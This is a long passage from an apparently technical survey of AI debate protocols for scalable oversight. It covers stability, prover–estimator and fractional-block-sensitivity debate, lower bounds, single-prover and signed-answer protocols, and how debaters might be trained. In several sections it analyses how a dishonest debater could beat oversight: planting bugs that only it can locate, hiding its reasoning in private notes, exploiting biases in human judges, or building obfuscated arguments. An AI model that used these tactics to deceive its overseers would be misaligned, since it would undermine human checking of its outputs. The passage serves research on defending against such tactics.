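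The 2025 definition required ρ to be below 1, and the main theorem used ρ = ½. Under the new definition, ρ can't be below 1 for any answer that errors can reverse, because Bob can claim that a whole sensitive block fails together. The rewards also changed. In 2025, each reward was ε(1 − ρ)/4 times the next. With ε = 0.01, ρ = ½ and two levels of splitting, the opening reward was about 1/512,000,000 of the final one, compared with 1/64 under the 2026 rules with ρ = 4.

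### Why voting no longer produces stability

The 2025 version also contained a theorem stating that a wide class of problems has stable arguments. The theorem assumed that every human judgement in the original argument had enough independent supporting evidence. Each piece of evidence had to be right with probability at least 1 − ε/4n, given the outcomes of the others, where n is the length of the question.

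The construction follows a method that John von Neumann published in 1956 for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. It starts with a tree of conjunctions of width w and replaces each input to a conjunction with a majority vote over κ copies of the subtree below it, where each copy gets fresh evidence. Over d levels, each original judgement needs κ^d independent pieces of evidence, which is 9,261 for κ = 21 and d = 3. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in 2025 that the resulting tree is (ε, ½)-stable.

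This theorem does not appear in the July 2026 version, and the formula for votes shows that its construction fails under the new definition. A conjunction of w true claims has ρ = w. If each claim becomes a unanimous vote of κ copies, where κ is odd, each vote has ρ = 2κ/(κ + 1), which is 1.5 for three copies and approaches 2 as κ grows. Bob can spread his doubt over the w votes, so the combined split has ρ between 1.5w and 2w, and the voting makes the argument less stable.

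Repetition helped in 2025 because the copies had to fail more or less independently. Now Bob can say that they all fail together, and no rule of the debate lets Alice challenge this, even if the evidence really is independent. She can dispute his marginal probability for a single copy, but he is only slightly wrong about that.

The 2025 theorem also had a weakness that Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged at the time: questions to the human-judgement oracle can't establish that pieces of evidence are independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an informal note that no specialist had checked, works out the consequences. If all the evidence shares a blind spot, a vote over any number of pieces fails as often as a single piece does. If every two pieces have a correlation of 0.01, the variance of the result never falls below that of 100 independent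 votes, however many votes are taken.

Redundancy can still lower ρ if it produces a single large vote, as with the 99 studies. It doesn't help when the argument remains a conjunction of many separate votes, because reversing any one of them is enough to change the result. Translating a problem into algebra, as the 1992 theorem on single provers does, artificially creates a great deal of redundancy. In the comments on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Irving said this would make stability easy to obtain if Alice didn't also have to know the answers to her subclaims.

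### Paying for sensitivity

Barnes objected in the same comments that the 2025 definition ruled out every argument in which errors can accumulate, including any proof that needs all its steps to be correct. The new definition allows such arguments, because giving every subclaim a weight of 1 always satisfies the dual program, so every split of width q is stable with ρ at most q. Alice can then win with any correct argument whose subclaims she can answer, if the rules set ρ high enough.

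A high ρ shrinks the honest reward and raises the number of debates needed for training to about ρ^d, whereas checking the whole tree takes q^d human answers. If ρ is at least q, debate saves no human effort.

Splitting a transcript into halves gives exactly this result. Here q = 2, and when both halves are correct, the formula gives ρ = 2/(2 − 2 + 1) = 2. There are log₂ T levels, and therefore

ρ^d = 2^(log₂ T) = T.

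For a transcript of about a million steps, training would need about a million debates with one human answer each, which is as many answers as checking every step would take. Splitting claims into more parts at each level doesn't help, because a conjunction of q correct parts has ρ = q, and q^d is still T. This tree exists for every computation that leads to a checkable answer, so the protocol can always handle such problems in principle. But the protocol saves human effort only if Alice can find a different tree with some redundancy.

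The caffeine tree has very little stability. Three of its four splits are conjunctions of width three, so it needs ρ = 3, which makes ρ^d equal to 9, the number of leaves. By contrast, consider a tree of six levels in which every claim depends on a majority of 99 subclaims, with 66 on the winning side. That tree has about 940 billion leaves, but its ρ^d is only about 3,400.

If a single level of that tree had one conjunction of width 99, the rules would require ρ = 99 at every level, and the entire saving would disappear. The completeness proof suggests giving each level its own ρ instead, since the sum still cancels as long as the reward grows by a factor of that level's ρ. The overall factor is then the product over the levels, 99 × 3.88⁵, or about 87,000.

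Barnes wrote that the requirements of stability and compactness trade off against each other, and that what matters is how quickly exploring the tree produces evidence about which debater is dishonest. Under the new definition, ρ^d measures this directly. A deep tree with a small ρ can cost the same as a shallow tree with a large one. (Li and colleagues prove that, for a given tree, no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better than ρ^d.)

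### Comparing ρ with the Lipschitz constant

The constant K in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' earlier protocol describes a whole computation, so it should be compared with ρ^d, or with the product of the ρ values if they differ between levels.

| Computation | K | Product of ρ over the levels |
|---|---|---|
| T judgements that must all hold | About T | T |
| Large vote, 90% "yes" | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Large vote, 60% "yes" | 10 | 6 |
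| Contract check, one lawyer per pair of clauses | About 44,850 | 44,850 |
| Contract check, 101 lawyers per pair | About 4.5 | About 100,000 |

For a single large vote in which a share s > ½ of the answers is "yes", K is 1/(s − ½) and ρ is s/(s − ½), so ρ is always between K/2 and K. The two also agree on a chain of judgements with no redundancy, but the protocols need different numbers of human answers. Ignoring constant factors, the earlier protocol needs K² answers, which is T² for the chain, while prover–estimator debate needs T.

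The last row shows the difference between K and ρ. K is calculated as if each answer were an independent draw, so majority votes lower it sharply. Under stability, Bob can claim that 41 of the roughly 91 lawyers who correctly see no conflict in one unknown pair are wrong together. This gives ρ = 91/41, or 2.2, for each vote, and the conjunction multiplies it by 44,850. Adding lawyers to each pair greatly reduces the work of checking the contract under the first protocol and about doubles it under the second.

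The robustness condition in *How to Avoid Debate* is closer to ρ than to K. If a computation keeps its output when any fraction ε of its answers is wrong, then its ρ is at most 1/ε. Li and colleagues show this by giving every answer the same weight in the dual program. Equal weights can make the bound looser than necessary. In the vote with 66 true subclaims out of 99, they give a bound of 99/17, or about 5.8, but ρ is only 3.88 because the 33 subclaims that Alice already concedes are false need no checking.

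## Whether any protocol can do without stability

Prover–estimator debate needs stable arguments because Bob can otherwise hide a large error about a claim in tiny errors about its subclaims. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published fractional-block-sensitivity debate, in which Bob measures how sensitive each split is and then picks a subclaim at random. He gives no estimates. The protocol covers the same class of problems, so it still needs stability, but its guarantees are stronger. Li and colleagues also proved that when human judgement is a black box, no protocol can settle a given tree of subclaims with much less checking.

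### Measuring sensitivity, then sampling

The rules fix the aggregator, the depth d and the limit ρ. Alice answers the original question, and each level of the debate then has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and states a yes or no for each. She loses if the aggregator doesn't turn these answers into the answer she gave for the claim.
2. Bob solves the dual linear program at the answers Alice has stated. This gives him a weight for each subclaim, and the total weight is the fractional block sensitivity. Alice loses if it is above ρ.
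3. Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, and Alice has to defend her answer to it at the next level.

At a leaf, a person answers the question, and Alice wins if her answer is the same.

The proof that this catches liars is short. Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, and let B be the set of subclaims she has answered wrongly. Reversing her answers in B would make all her answers right, and the aggregator would then return the right answer for the claim instead of hers. B is therefore a sensitive block at her stated answers. The dual program gives every sensitive block a total weight of at least 1, and Alice passes step 2 only if all the weights together come to at most ρ. So

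P[Bob picks a subclaim in B] = (weight of B)/(weight of all subclaims) ≥ 1/ρ.

When he does, Alice must defend a wrong answer at the next level, where the same reasoning applies. Unless she has already lost, she reaches the leaf with a wrong answer, and the judge rules against her. She loses with probability at least ρ^(−d).

The proof relies on the aggregator being right whenever all the subclaim answers are right. Otherwise Alice could list 99 studies that show a benefit, leave out 200 that don't, and answer every subclaim truthfully. So Li and colleagues let the aggregator reject any split that a person couldn't easily verify.

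### A tree of 970,299 leaves

Suppose the tree has three levels, every claim is a majority vote over 99 subclaims, and the rules set ρ = 4. Alice says that 66 of the 99 subclaims hold. The best weights are 1/17 for each of those 66 and zero for the other 33. They add up to 66/17, or about 3.88, which is below ρ, so she passes the check, and Bob picks one of the 66 at random. If the claim is false, at most 49 of the 99 subclaims hold, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 are false. Bob therefore picks a false one with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%.

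With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an Alice who gives a false answer loses a single run of the debate with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64. An honest Alice with a suitable tree never loses, so one loss is enough to reject an answer. A false answer survives k runs with probability at most (63/64)^k, which falls below 1% at k = 293. Each run needs one answer from a person, so people answer 293 questions about a tree with 99³ = 970,299 leaves. Alice states 297 subclaims in each run, or about 87,000 in total.

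These figures assume a judge who makes no mistakes. If people misjudge 1% of leaves at random, an honest Alice gets through 293 runs without a loss only about 5% of the time. Asking several more people whenever she loses would deal with random mistakes, though not with a mistake that most people share.

Now suppose that only 50 of the 99 subclaims hold at the top level. The claim is true, but its sensitivity is 50, so Alice loses at once if she states the real count. She could pass the check by pretending that 66 hold, but Bob would then pick one of her 16 false answers 24% of the time, and she would have to defend it for two more levels. Over 293 runs, she would be about as likely to lose as someone defending a false claim. The protocol therefore rejects a true claim here, as prover–estimator debate might.

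### What Bob no longer has to know

In prover–estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on which Alice he is facing, and the theorem gives him a circuit whose size grows with 2^(3q). For q = 99, that factor alone is about 10⁸⁹. In the new protocol, he plays the same way against every Alice and doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, or even how likely each one is. The guarantee holds however much computing power Alice has. Once the parties have agreed on the aggregator, ordinary software could play Bob's part.

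Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument that a number is prime because none of ten intervals contains a factor. All ten subclaims must hold, so the sensitivity is 10. With ρ = 4, she now loses before anyone has to look for a factor. In a stable argument, she can't confine the flaw to one subclaim, so checking the argument at random would reveal a flaw, which is Barnes and Christiano's condition for trusting it.

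But a debate can still fail to expose a false statement when every conjunction is narrow. In Barnes and Christiano's other example, Alice defends a false statement with two evenly balanced statements, exactly one of which is false, and repeats this for 20 levels. Each split has a sensitivity of only 2 and passes the check. Bob reaches the single false leaf about once in a million runs, which is no better than picking one of the million leaves at random. So the rules have to limit the depth as well as ρ, or allow enough runs.

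The guarantee also holds for each question separately, not just on average as in prover–estimator debate. If a researcher runs the debate 293 times on the caffeine question alone and Alice's answer is wrong, she will lose at least one run with 99% probability. This is true even if she changes her story between runs, because the bound applies to each run regardless of what she said in the others.

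Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters, whereas prover–estimator debate guarantees only a Stackelberg equilibrium. Honesty is clearly dominant for an Alice who has a stable tree and knows the answers in it, because it wins her every run whatever Bob does. For Bob, it is only approximately dominant. If he knew which answers were false, he could pick one at every level and be certain to win a single run, while sampling might win him only one run in 64. Over 293 runs, though, sampling gives him at least a 99% chance of winning, so knowing the false answers would raise his chance by at most one percentage point.

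### The cost of finding the weights

Li and colleagues give no running time for Bob's linear program. It has only q unknowns, but it has a constraint for every sensitive block, and there can be almost 2^q of those. The program can therefore have up to about a thousand constraints for 10 subclaims, a million for 20, and 6 × 10²⁹ for 99. In the theory, q is usually a constant, so 2^q is also a constant, but 99 subclaims are far too many to handle block by block.

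There is probably no fast method for an arbitrary aggregator. Even deciding whether any pattern of answers would change the aggregator's output amounts to the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP problem with no known fast algorithm.

The proof works for any weights that give every sensitive block a total of at least 1 and add up to at most ρ. Bob can therefore use weights that aren't the best possible, and for many aggregators he can write them down directly. Suppose 20 large studies count for three votes each and 79 small ones count for one, so a majority is 70 of the 139 votes. Alice says that studies with 93 votes between them show a benefit. To reverse the result, false answers must account for at least 24 of those votes. Bob can give each of these studies a weight equal to its votes divided by 24, and zero to the rest. Every sensitive block then has a weight of at least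 1, and all the weights add up to 93/24, or about 3.88. Among the studies that Alice says show a benefit, Bob checks each large one three times as often as each small one.

If Bob's weights are poor, an honest Alice may lose a debate she deserved to win, because his total may exceed ρ when better weights would have kept it below. The parties can avoid this by agreeing on aggregators for which good weights are known, such as votes and conjunctions, but this restricts the kinds of argument Alice can use.

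### A lower bound for black-box judgement

Li and colleagues treat the judge and an honest Bob as a single checker in their lower bound. The checker sees the whole tree at the start, has unlimited computing power and can talk to Alice without limit, but can query the human-judgement oracle at most m times. A real judge and Bob have fewer advantages, so any limit on this checker also applies to them.

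The theorem concerns a tree in which every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ. For any such checker, there is a second set of human judgements that reverses the answer at the top of the tree but changes the checker's probability of accepting by at most m/ρ^d. If the checker is to be right with probability 1 − ε under both sets of judgements, then

m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^d.

The majority tree illustrates the proof. Suppose every true claim has 66 true subclaims and every false claim has 33. Reversing the answer at the top requires reversing 17 of its 66 true subclaims. Reversing each of those requires reversing 17 claims one level down, and reversing each of those requires changing 17 leaves, for a total of 17³ = 4,913 leaves. These can be any of 66³ = 287,496 leaves. If we choose 17 of the 66 at random at each step, each of those leaves is changed with probability (17/66)³, or about 1 in 58.5.

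A checker who asks m questions therefore hits a changed leaf with probability at most m/58.5. If he misses them all, he sees what he would have seen before the change, because a lying Alice can behave as she would have then. To accept every true answer and reject 99% of false ones, he needs at least 58 questions. With ρ set to 66/17, fractional-block-sensitivity debate needs 268 questions, less than five times this lower bound.

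Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal, meaning it is close to the best possible on each tree, not just the hardest ones. How much this rules out depends on the theorem's assumptions.

The proof requires every leaf to be a different question, because if 99 subclaims come down to the same question, one answer settles them all. It also treats the answers to different questions as unrelated, since it changes an arbitrary set of them and keeps the rest the same. But real judgements are related, so the second set of judgements in the proof may be one that no actual person would give. If 30 of the caffeine studies used the same faulty exam, for example, a person who rejects one for that reason will reject the others, and a checker who knew this could ask fewer questions.

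The theorem counts the queries needed to evaluate a fixed tree. A different argument for the same claim might need fewer, and Alice is free to use a better tree if she can find one. For instance, a tree that looks for factors of N in 10⁶ separate intervals has a sensitivity of 10⁶ when N is prime, so its leaves would need about a million queries if only an oracle could answer them. The Miller–Rabin test settles the same claim without any oracle queries.

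The lower bound also requires every split to have a sensitivity of at least ρ, whereas the protocol requires a sensitivity of at most ρ, so the two results match only when all splits are equally sensitive. Suppose one of the three levels in the example consists of conjunctions of 99 true subclaims. The rules then require ρ = 99, which guarantees only one success in 970,299 runs, while the lower bound with ρ = 3.88 is still only 58 questions. Both proofs work level by level, so setting a separate limit for each level would make the two results match at 99 × 3.88², or about 1,500.

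Finally, the proof lets Alice play any strategy, including ones that no efficient debater could carry out. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might exploit the limits on her computing power, since Bob can solve the same problems she can. One attempt of this kind was to test a copy of Alice on a factoring problem that Bob had made up.

### One human question or hundreds

Doubly-efficient debate seems to contradict the lower bound. When the judge is predictable, the protocol needs no stability, and a person answers at most one question. This holds even for the contract check, where one wrong answer out of 44,850 reverses the result.

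The lower bound counts Bob's queries together with the judge's. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob has to go through the whole transcript and predict a person's answer wherever it contains a human judgement. On the full tree this takes time proportional to q^d, which Li and colleagues consider infeasible in most cases. So a protocol can do without stability if the debaters can work through the entire argument.

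Bob can make the same exchange in the new protocol. He plays the 293 runs against Alice, predicts the human answer at each leaf himself, and asks a person only when he thinks Alice's answer is wrong. If she is honest, the person agrees with her and she wins.

| Procedure for the majority tree | Questions to people | Leaves that Bob judges himself |
|---|---|---|
| People check every leaf | 970,299 | None |
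| Doubly-efficient debate | At most 1 | Up to 970,299 |
| Fractional-block-sensitivity debate | Up to 293 | None |
| The same, with Bob screening the leaves | At most 1 | Up to 293 |

The last row requires very little human time, but Bob can no longer be simple software. He has to predict human judgement well and be honest about it, because if he stays silent, a false answer gets through.

### Robust computations with a single prover

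If Bob's work amounts to choosing random places to look, a second debater may be unnecessary. *How to Avoid Debate*, published in July 2026, gives protocols with only one AI system, the prover, and a verifier who asks the oracle a few questions. Since no single-prover protocol works for every computation with an oracle, one version requires the computation to be ε-robust, meaning a fraction ε of wrong answers can't change its output.

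The simplest protocol for robust computations uses cryptography:

1. The prover runs the whole computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer. She sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the list, computed with a hash tree. She can later reveal any entry and show that it was on the list, but she can't feasibly change one.
2. She gives a short cryptographic proof that the program outputs "yes" when it receives the answers on the list.
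3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the oracle checks the answers.

If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the probability that all 2/ε checks miss them is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 14%. Otherwise, robustness ensures that the output is still right. With ε = 1%, the verifier asks 200 questions, regardless of the length of the list. Asking 459 would reduce the chance of missing the lie to 1%.

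This protocol is secure only against provers who can't break the cryptography. *How to Avoid Debate* also gives one that is secure against provers with unlimited computing power. Later questions may depend on earlier answers, so a dishonest prover could try to rewrite early entries after learning which later ones the verifier wants to see. To prevent this, the prover has to send checksums of the list at the start. The number of questions now also grows with the number of rounds in which questions depend on earlier answers. The verifier's computing time includes a term proportional to ε times the number of questions in the whole computation times the depth of the circuit. For a million questions and ε = 1%, that is 10,000 times the depth, although software can do this part.

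Robustness implies stability, with ρ at most 1/ε, but the reverse doesn't hold. A conjunction with a single false subclaim has a sensitivity of 1 but is not robust, because one wrong answer about that subclaim would reverse its output.

Sampling every answer equally can waste effort even when a computation is robust. Reversing the majority tree's result requires changing 4,913 of its 970,299 leaves, or about 0.5%, so a verifier who samples equally needs 908 questions to catch a lie with 99% probability. Bob needs 268 because he skips the subclaims that Alice concedes. The single prover also has to work through all 970,299 leaves before she can produce the fingerprint, and the program must be fixed in advance as a circuit. In fractional-block-sensitivity debate, Alice splits only the claims that Bob picks. But the single-prover protocol doesn't need the computation to have a tree of meaningful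 subclaims that the prover can answer one by one.

### Judges with algebraic structure

*How to Avoid Debate* also has a protocol that needs neither robustness nor a second debater and queries the oracle only once. It assumes the oracle is a low-degree polynomial P over a finite field (a finite set of numbers with its own addition and multiplication).

The prover encodes the questions in her computation as a polynomial G, so that G(1) is the first question, G(2) the second, and so on. She encodes the answers as a polynomial F. If she is honest, F(z) = P(G(z)) at every point z. She commits to both polynomials and proves cryptographically that the program outputs "yes" with these questions and answers. The verifier then picks a random point u, has her reveal G(u) and F(u), and asks the oracle the single question G(u).

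If even one of her answers is false, F and P(G) are different polynomials. Different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once, so a lie about one answer shows up at almost every point. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 1,000 and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, a random point fails to reveal the lie with probability about 2^(−98). This would be enough for the contract check, which random sampling could not handle without a lot of work.

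G(u) almost never encodes a real question. A lawyer can say whether two clauses conflict, but a random element of the field doesn't describe any clauses. The 1992 theorem about single provers has the same problem.

Every table of yes-or-no answers, including a table of a person's judgements, agrees with some low-degree polynomial in several variables. The difficulty is calculating the polynomial's value at a random point, which is a weighted sum of all the entries in the table. The owner of a database can calculate this sum, but a table of human answers to 4,000-bit questions has 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ entries, too many to add up. A model that predicts people correctly 99% of the time wouldn't help, because changing a single entry changes the polynomial's value at almost every point.

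*How to Avoid Debate* presents the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. If developers replaced the human judge with such a model, ordinary single-prover proofs would apply, because the developers could read the model's code and the judge would no longer be a black box. But those proofs would establish only what the model would say, and someone would still have to check whether it agrees with people. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that classical methods of opening the black box will carry over to human judgement, since these would essentially require reading the code that implements it. They leave open whether some weaker assumption about the judge could help.

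### Signed answers

In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) mainly study how to check outputs that an AI system has computed from confidential data, such as medical records. Their protocol changes the oracle so that it attaches a digital signature to every answer. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and anyone can verify it. They prove that, with such an oracle, a single prover can convince a fast verifier of the result of any computation, without assuming robustness or an honest opponent. The proof assumes standard cryptography and a signer who signs only genuine answers.

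The lower bound of Li and colleagues doesn't apply here. Its proof changes some of the judge's answers and lets Alice keep using the old ones, which the judge would never have signed.

With signatures, the verifier doesn't have to repeat questions, but the oracle still has to answer each one once. When the oracle is a laboratory instrument or a database, this may take little effort. When it is a person, that person has to give and sign every judgement in the computation, because a model's prediction of their answer would be unsigned. For the contract check, a lawyer would have to sign 44,850 answers, which would take the 1,500 hours that debate was meant to save.

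## What the debaters must know and what training must supply

The theorems let both debaters query the human-judgement oracle freely, so they assume that an AI system can predict people's answers. They also make assumptions about whether Alice can answer her own subclaims and whether Bob knows what she knows. The three protocols rely on these assumptions to different degrees.

| Assumption | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover–estimator debate | Fractional-block-sensitivity debate |
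|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters predict human answers | Alice and Bob | Alice, and Bob by consulting her | Alice |
| Solvability: Alice can answer every subclaim in her own tree | Replaced by writing out the whole argument | Needed for an honest Alice to win | Needed for an honest Alice to win |
| Bob has the same knowledge as Alice | Not needed if he can run the program | Needed to stop a dishonest Alice | Not needed |

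### Predicting what people would say

In doubly-efficient debate, the transcript of the contract check contains 44,850 predicted answers. If Alice is right about 99.9% of them, about 45 are wrong, and she loses if Bob points to any one of those. A Bob trained from the same model may share her mistakes and miss them, but the theorem guarantees that she wins against every Bob, including one who finds them. Shared mistakes are also a danger when Alice lies, because Bob can't refute a false entry that he would have predicted himself.

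In prover–estimator debate, Alice's predictions have to become more accurate as the tree gets deeper. Suppose ρ = 4 and d = 2, and Bob gives a true claim a probability of 0. He can shrink this error to 1/4 at the next level and 1/16 at the leaf, so Alice has to earn her whole reward by betting against his last 1/16. If she mispredicts the person's answer with probability a, she gains 1/16 with probability 1 − a and loses 15/16 with probability a. Her average is

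(1 − a)/16 − 15a/16 = 1/16 − a.

If she is wrong about one leaf in 16, she earns nothing from a Bob who lied completely. In general, her error rate must be well below 1/ρ^d. For the six-level tree of majority votes, where ρ^d is about 3,400, an error rate of one in 3,400 would be too high.

Fractional-block-sensitivity debate is just as demanding if a single loss is enough to reject an answer. To have a 95% chance of getting through 293 runs without a loss, an honest Alice can mispredict only about one leaf in 5,700. The rules could allow a few losses, but catching a liar would then take more runs.

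Accurate predictions of human answers also reproduce people's biases. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner asked what happens if people tend to believe positively worded claims and doubt negatively worded ones. Suppose they accept that a treatment works for at least 90% of patients, but reject the equivalent claim that it fails for at most 10%. Alice can start with one wording and use the other as a subclaim. She can then exploit Bob's estimates whether he predicts both human answers, which makes his estimates contradict each other, or keeps them consistent, which makes him wrong about one of the answers.

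Irving agreed that this is a big problem. He described debate as a faster way to evaluate a large computation that would otherwise explore every branch of the argument. If biased answers make the slow computation unsafe, a debate that reproduces its results is unsafe too. He thought some protocols might be robust to some kinds of systematic error.

### Answering one's own subclaims

The formal definition of solvability requires one model to have a single strategy that, for all but a small share of questions, correctly answers the original question and every subclaim in the tree, and supplies the evidence examined at the leaves. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as capturing problems where an AI system in some sense "knows" the answer, because it can answer any part of the argument if asked.

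Only an honest Alice needs her subclaims to be solvable. The soundness theorem allows a dishonest Alice to use subclaims that nobody can answer. But if an honest Alice can't answer her own subclaims, she can't tell which of Bob's estimates is furthest from the truth, or in which direction, so she has no way to collect her reward. In fractional-block-sensitivity debate, she has to state an answer to every subclaim, and Bob may pick one she guessed wrong.

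Solvability also rules out the algebraic shortcut to stability that Irving mentioned, in which Alice extends a problem to a polynomial over a finite field.

The construction is easiest to see for a claim that two things, x and y, both hold. If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, the answer is the product xy. The product also has a value when x and y are other numbers, and these extra values constrain one another. Take the points (3, 4), (5, 7) and (7, 10), which lie on a straight line through (1, 1). Their products are 12, 35 and 70. Along any line, xy is a polynomial of degree at most two, so three values determine the rest. Here they give the value at (1, 1) as

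3 × 12 − 3 × 35 + 70 = 1.

Every other line through (1, 1) gives a separate check of the same fact. (Ordinary numbers are used here, but a large enough finite field works in the same way.)

With 1,000 lines, Alice has 3,000 subclaims about individual values, and she can let the majority of the lines decide. Bob then has to spoil 500 lines to reverse the result, and one wrong value spoils a line. He can do this by making each value wrong with probability only 1/6, which gives ρ = 6. This is no improvement for a claim with two inputs, since a plain conjunction of two has ρ = 2. But the 6 comes from the three values in each check and does not depend on the number of subclaims. More elaborate encodings, from the theory of probabilistically checkable proofs, need only a few values per check however long the computation is, so ρ stays small, whereas a plain conjunction of T steps has ρ = T.

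Each value in such an encoding depends on the whole computation. If Alice can write out the computation in full, she can work out the values, but then she could have used doubly-efficient debate. If she can't, her argument is stable but nobody can answer its subclaims. The values also don't correspond to questions that a person could judge, an obstacle that single-prover protocols also face.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an honest Alice may go unrewarded if her only solvable arguments are unstable, even when both debaters know the right answer.

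### When only Alice knows where the flaw is

In the example of a program with one broken part in ten, Alice earns 0.9 from prover–estimator debate if she alone knows which part is broken. With ρ = 4 and one level of splitting, an honest Alice can secure only 1/16, so planting bugs would earn her about 14 times as much.

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving responded to this case by saying that the debaters should be the same model or similar ones. Gurkenglas, the reader who had raised it, expected good reasons for this, such as a proof that no protocol could work otherwise, but couldn't find the assumption stated anywhere. Irving conceded that they had failed to spell it out after working with it for years. He thought Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from Bob if the two are similar and Bob can see either her thoughts or her context (the text she is working from).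 He wrote that any result of this kind needs some version of the rule that "B knows what A knows".

The soundness theorem builds in this rule by letting Bob consult Alice while he works out his estimates. In the example, he can show a copy of her an estimate of 0.9 for every part and see which part she picks. If she picks part four, he lowers his estimate for part four to 0 and raises the others to 1. Her choice has revealed the bug, so she can no longer benefit from it.

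This works only if the copy behaves as Alice would. In the formal model it always does, because her moves depend only on the question and the messages so far. A language model's moves may also depend on private notes, such as a hidden chain of thought in which it decided where to put the bug. A copy without those notes would have to guess the location, so Bob would learn nothing from its choice. Even if both debaters use the same network, developers who want the theorem to apply would have to give Bob access to the notes or prevent Alice from keeping any.

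In fractional-block-sensitivity debate, Alice's private knowledge gives her no such advantage, because Bob chooses the subclaim at random.

### Could the debaters have found a flaw?

A correct proof that the Miller–Rabin test is reliable is a conjunction, because it depends on every lemma being right. So is the false argument that a large number N is prime because none of a long list of intervals contains a factor. Bob can express a little doubt about every part of either argument. If a lemma were false, debaters who understood the mathematics could find it quickly, but they have no such way to find the interval that contains a factor.

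In her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes hopes for a protocol that can tell these cases apart. It would treat an argument as reliable if its structure matched the debaters' understanding, so that they could easily tell which branch contained any flaw, and as unreliable if they couldn't locate its flaws. An honest Alice could then win with a long argument that a single error would ruin, which takes a great deal of resources in prover–estimator debate.

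This is why Barnes says the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post. The July 2026 rules let Alice win with a delicate proof if ρ is high enough. But they don't take into account whether she could have found a mistake in it, so they treat her the same whether or not she understands the proof.

A protocol of the kind Barnes wants would have to test what the debaters could do if an argument contained an error. Bob's idea of giving a copy of Alice a factoring problem of his own is such a test, but the copy's failure counts against Alice only if his problem is no harder than the real one.

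Even this protocol would not use everything a model knows. Barnes points out that models may know things without having an argument for them that a person could understand. Getting a model to report such things is part of a broader problem called eliciting latent knowledge.

Barnes also has some hope that obfuscated arguments will be rare in practice. She thinks her recipe for building them, which uses evenly balanced statements, may well fail under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. The people in her experiments may also have used poor tactics, and might have won more often by drawing on several independent lines of evidence.

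Pfau asked whether the small circuits for Bob matter in practice, and whether Barnes already saw obfuscation as a threat only to completeness. She did, but Pfau thought the result should still be significant news to most people who knew about the problem. He expects language models to apply much of what they learn on checkable tasks to looser questions, such as which experiment to run next. He thinks the practical value of debate depends on how much training it takes to make this transfer more reliable.

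### Advice for training

None of the theorems guarantees that training will produce the honest strategies they describe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make three recommendations for experiments.

- **Different roles.** In most experiments so far, the debaters have had the same task and differed only in who speaks first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would have Alice propose a solution and defend it with evidence, while Bob looks for flaws and judges how plausible the evidence is.
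- **Explicit probabilities.** Bob should state how likely each subclaim is. Developers can estimate this by sampling several answers from the model, or by reading off the probabilities it assigns to the words "yes" and "no". They could also have both models go through an argument step by step and compare their probabilities at each step.
- **More updates for Bob.** Each time training changes Alice, it should change Bob several times. Alice then learns from debates against an opponent who has had time to adapt to her current strategy, as a Stackelberg equilibrium requires.

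### Learning how the judge decides

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that earlier theory mostly analyses debaters who already know how the judge decides. In their model, the debaters have to learn this. In each round, Alice answers a new question, the two sides exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The right answer is the one Alice could defend against every possible reply, but the debaters see only the verdict on the debate they had. A wrong answer counts as a mistake even if Alice wins the debate.

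The first example has one yes-or-no question, repeated in every round, and two arguments that Alice can use. With the good argument, the judge gives the right answer whatever Bob replies. With the bad one, the judge gives whatever answer Bob names. Alice doesn't know which argument is good, so she sticks with one answer and one argument until she loses. If Bob always agrees with her, there is a one-in-four chance that she starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument, wins every debate and so never switches. Over T rounds, the average number of mistakes is therefore at least T/4.

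Bob's seemingly perverse behaviour minimises his losses in the worst case, because he loses every round anyway against an Alice with the right answer and the good argument. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses he could have avoided, which they call his regret. To minimise regret, he has to contradict Alice, and she then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before finding the right combination. In general, Alice's mistakes can't outnumber the sum of the two debaters' regrets, because whenever she gives a wrong answer, either she loses or Bob has missed a chance to beat her.

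If Bob were trained by reinforcement, he would get more reward in this example by contradicting Alice, so he probably wouldn't keep agreeing with her. The result is mainly a reason to define optimal play carefully.

Lechner and colleagues also compare competing debaters with cooperating ones, who together try to make as few mistakes as possible. In their example, the judge reveals the answer to one special question after any debate about it. The answer to every other question is "no", but Alice can be sure of defending it only if she guesses a hidden bit that is different each time. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, on the special question, while competing debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can make T/2 mistakes.

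Alice loses half her debates over a long run of ordinary questions whatever she does, so answering the special question at random forever is still optimal by the worst-case standard. But remembering the first verdict on the special question is also optimal by that standard, and it limits her to at most one mistake on that question. The theorem therefore shows that competing debaters may fail to learn, but it does not show that competition makes them fail. Cooperation also assumes that both debaters want Alice to find the truth, which is what developers use debate to bring about.

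For cooperating debaters, Lechner and colleagues define a "debate learning dimension" d, the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case. For every d, there are problems where k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to kd. A randomized strategy always keeps the average number of mistakes to at most 16kd. When a learner is given the answers directly, k wrong answers cause only about k mistakes, plus terms that matter less as k grows.

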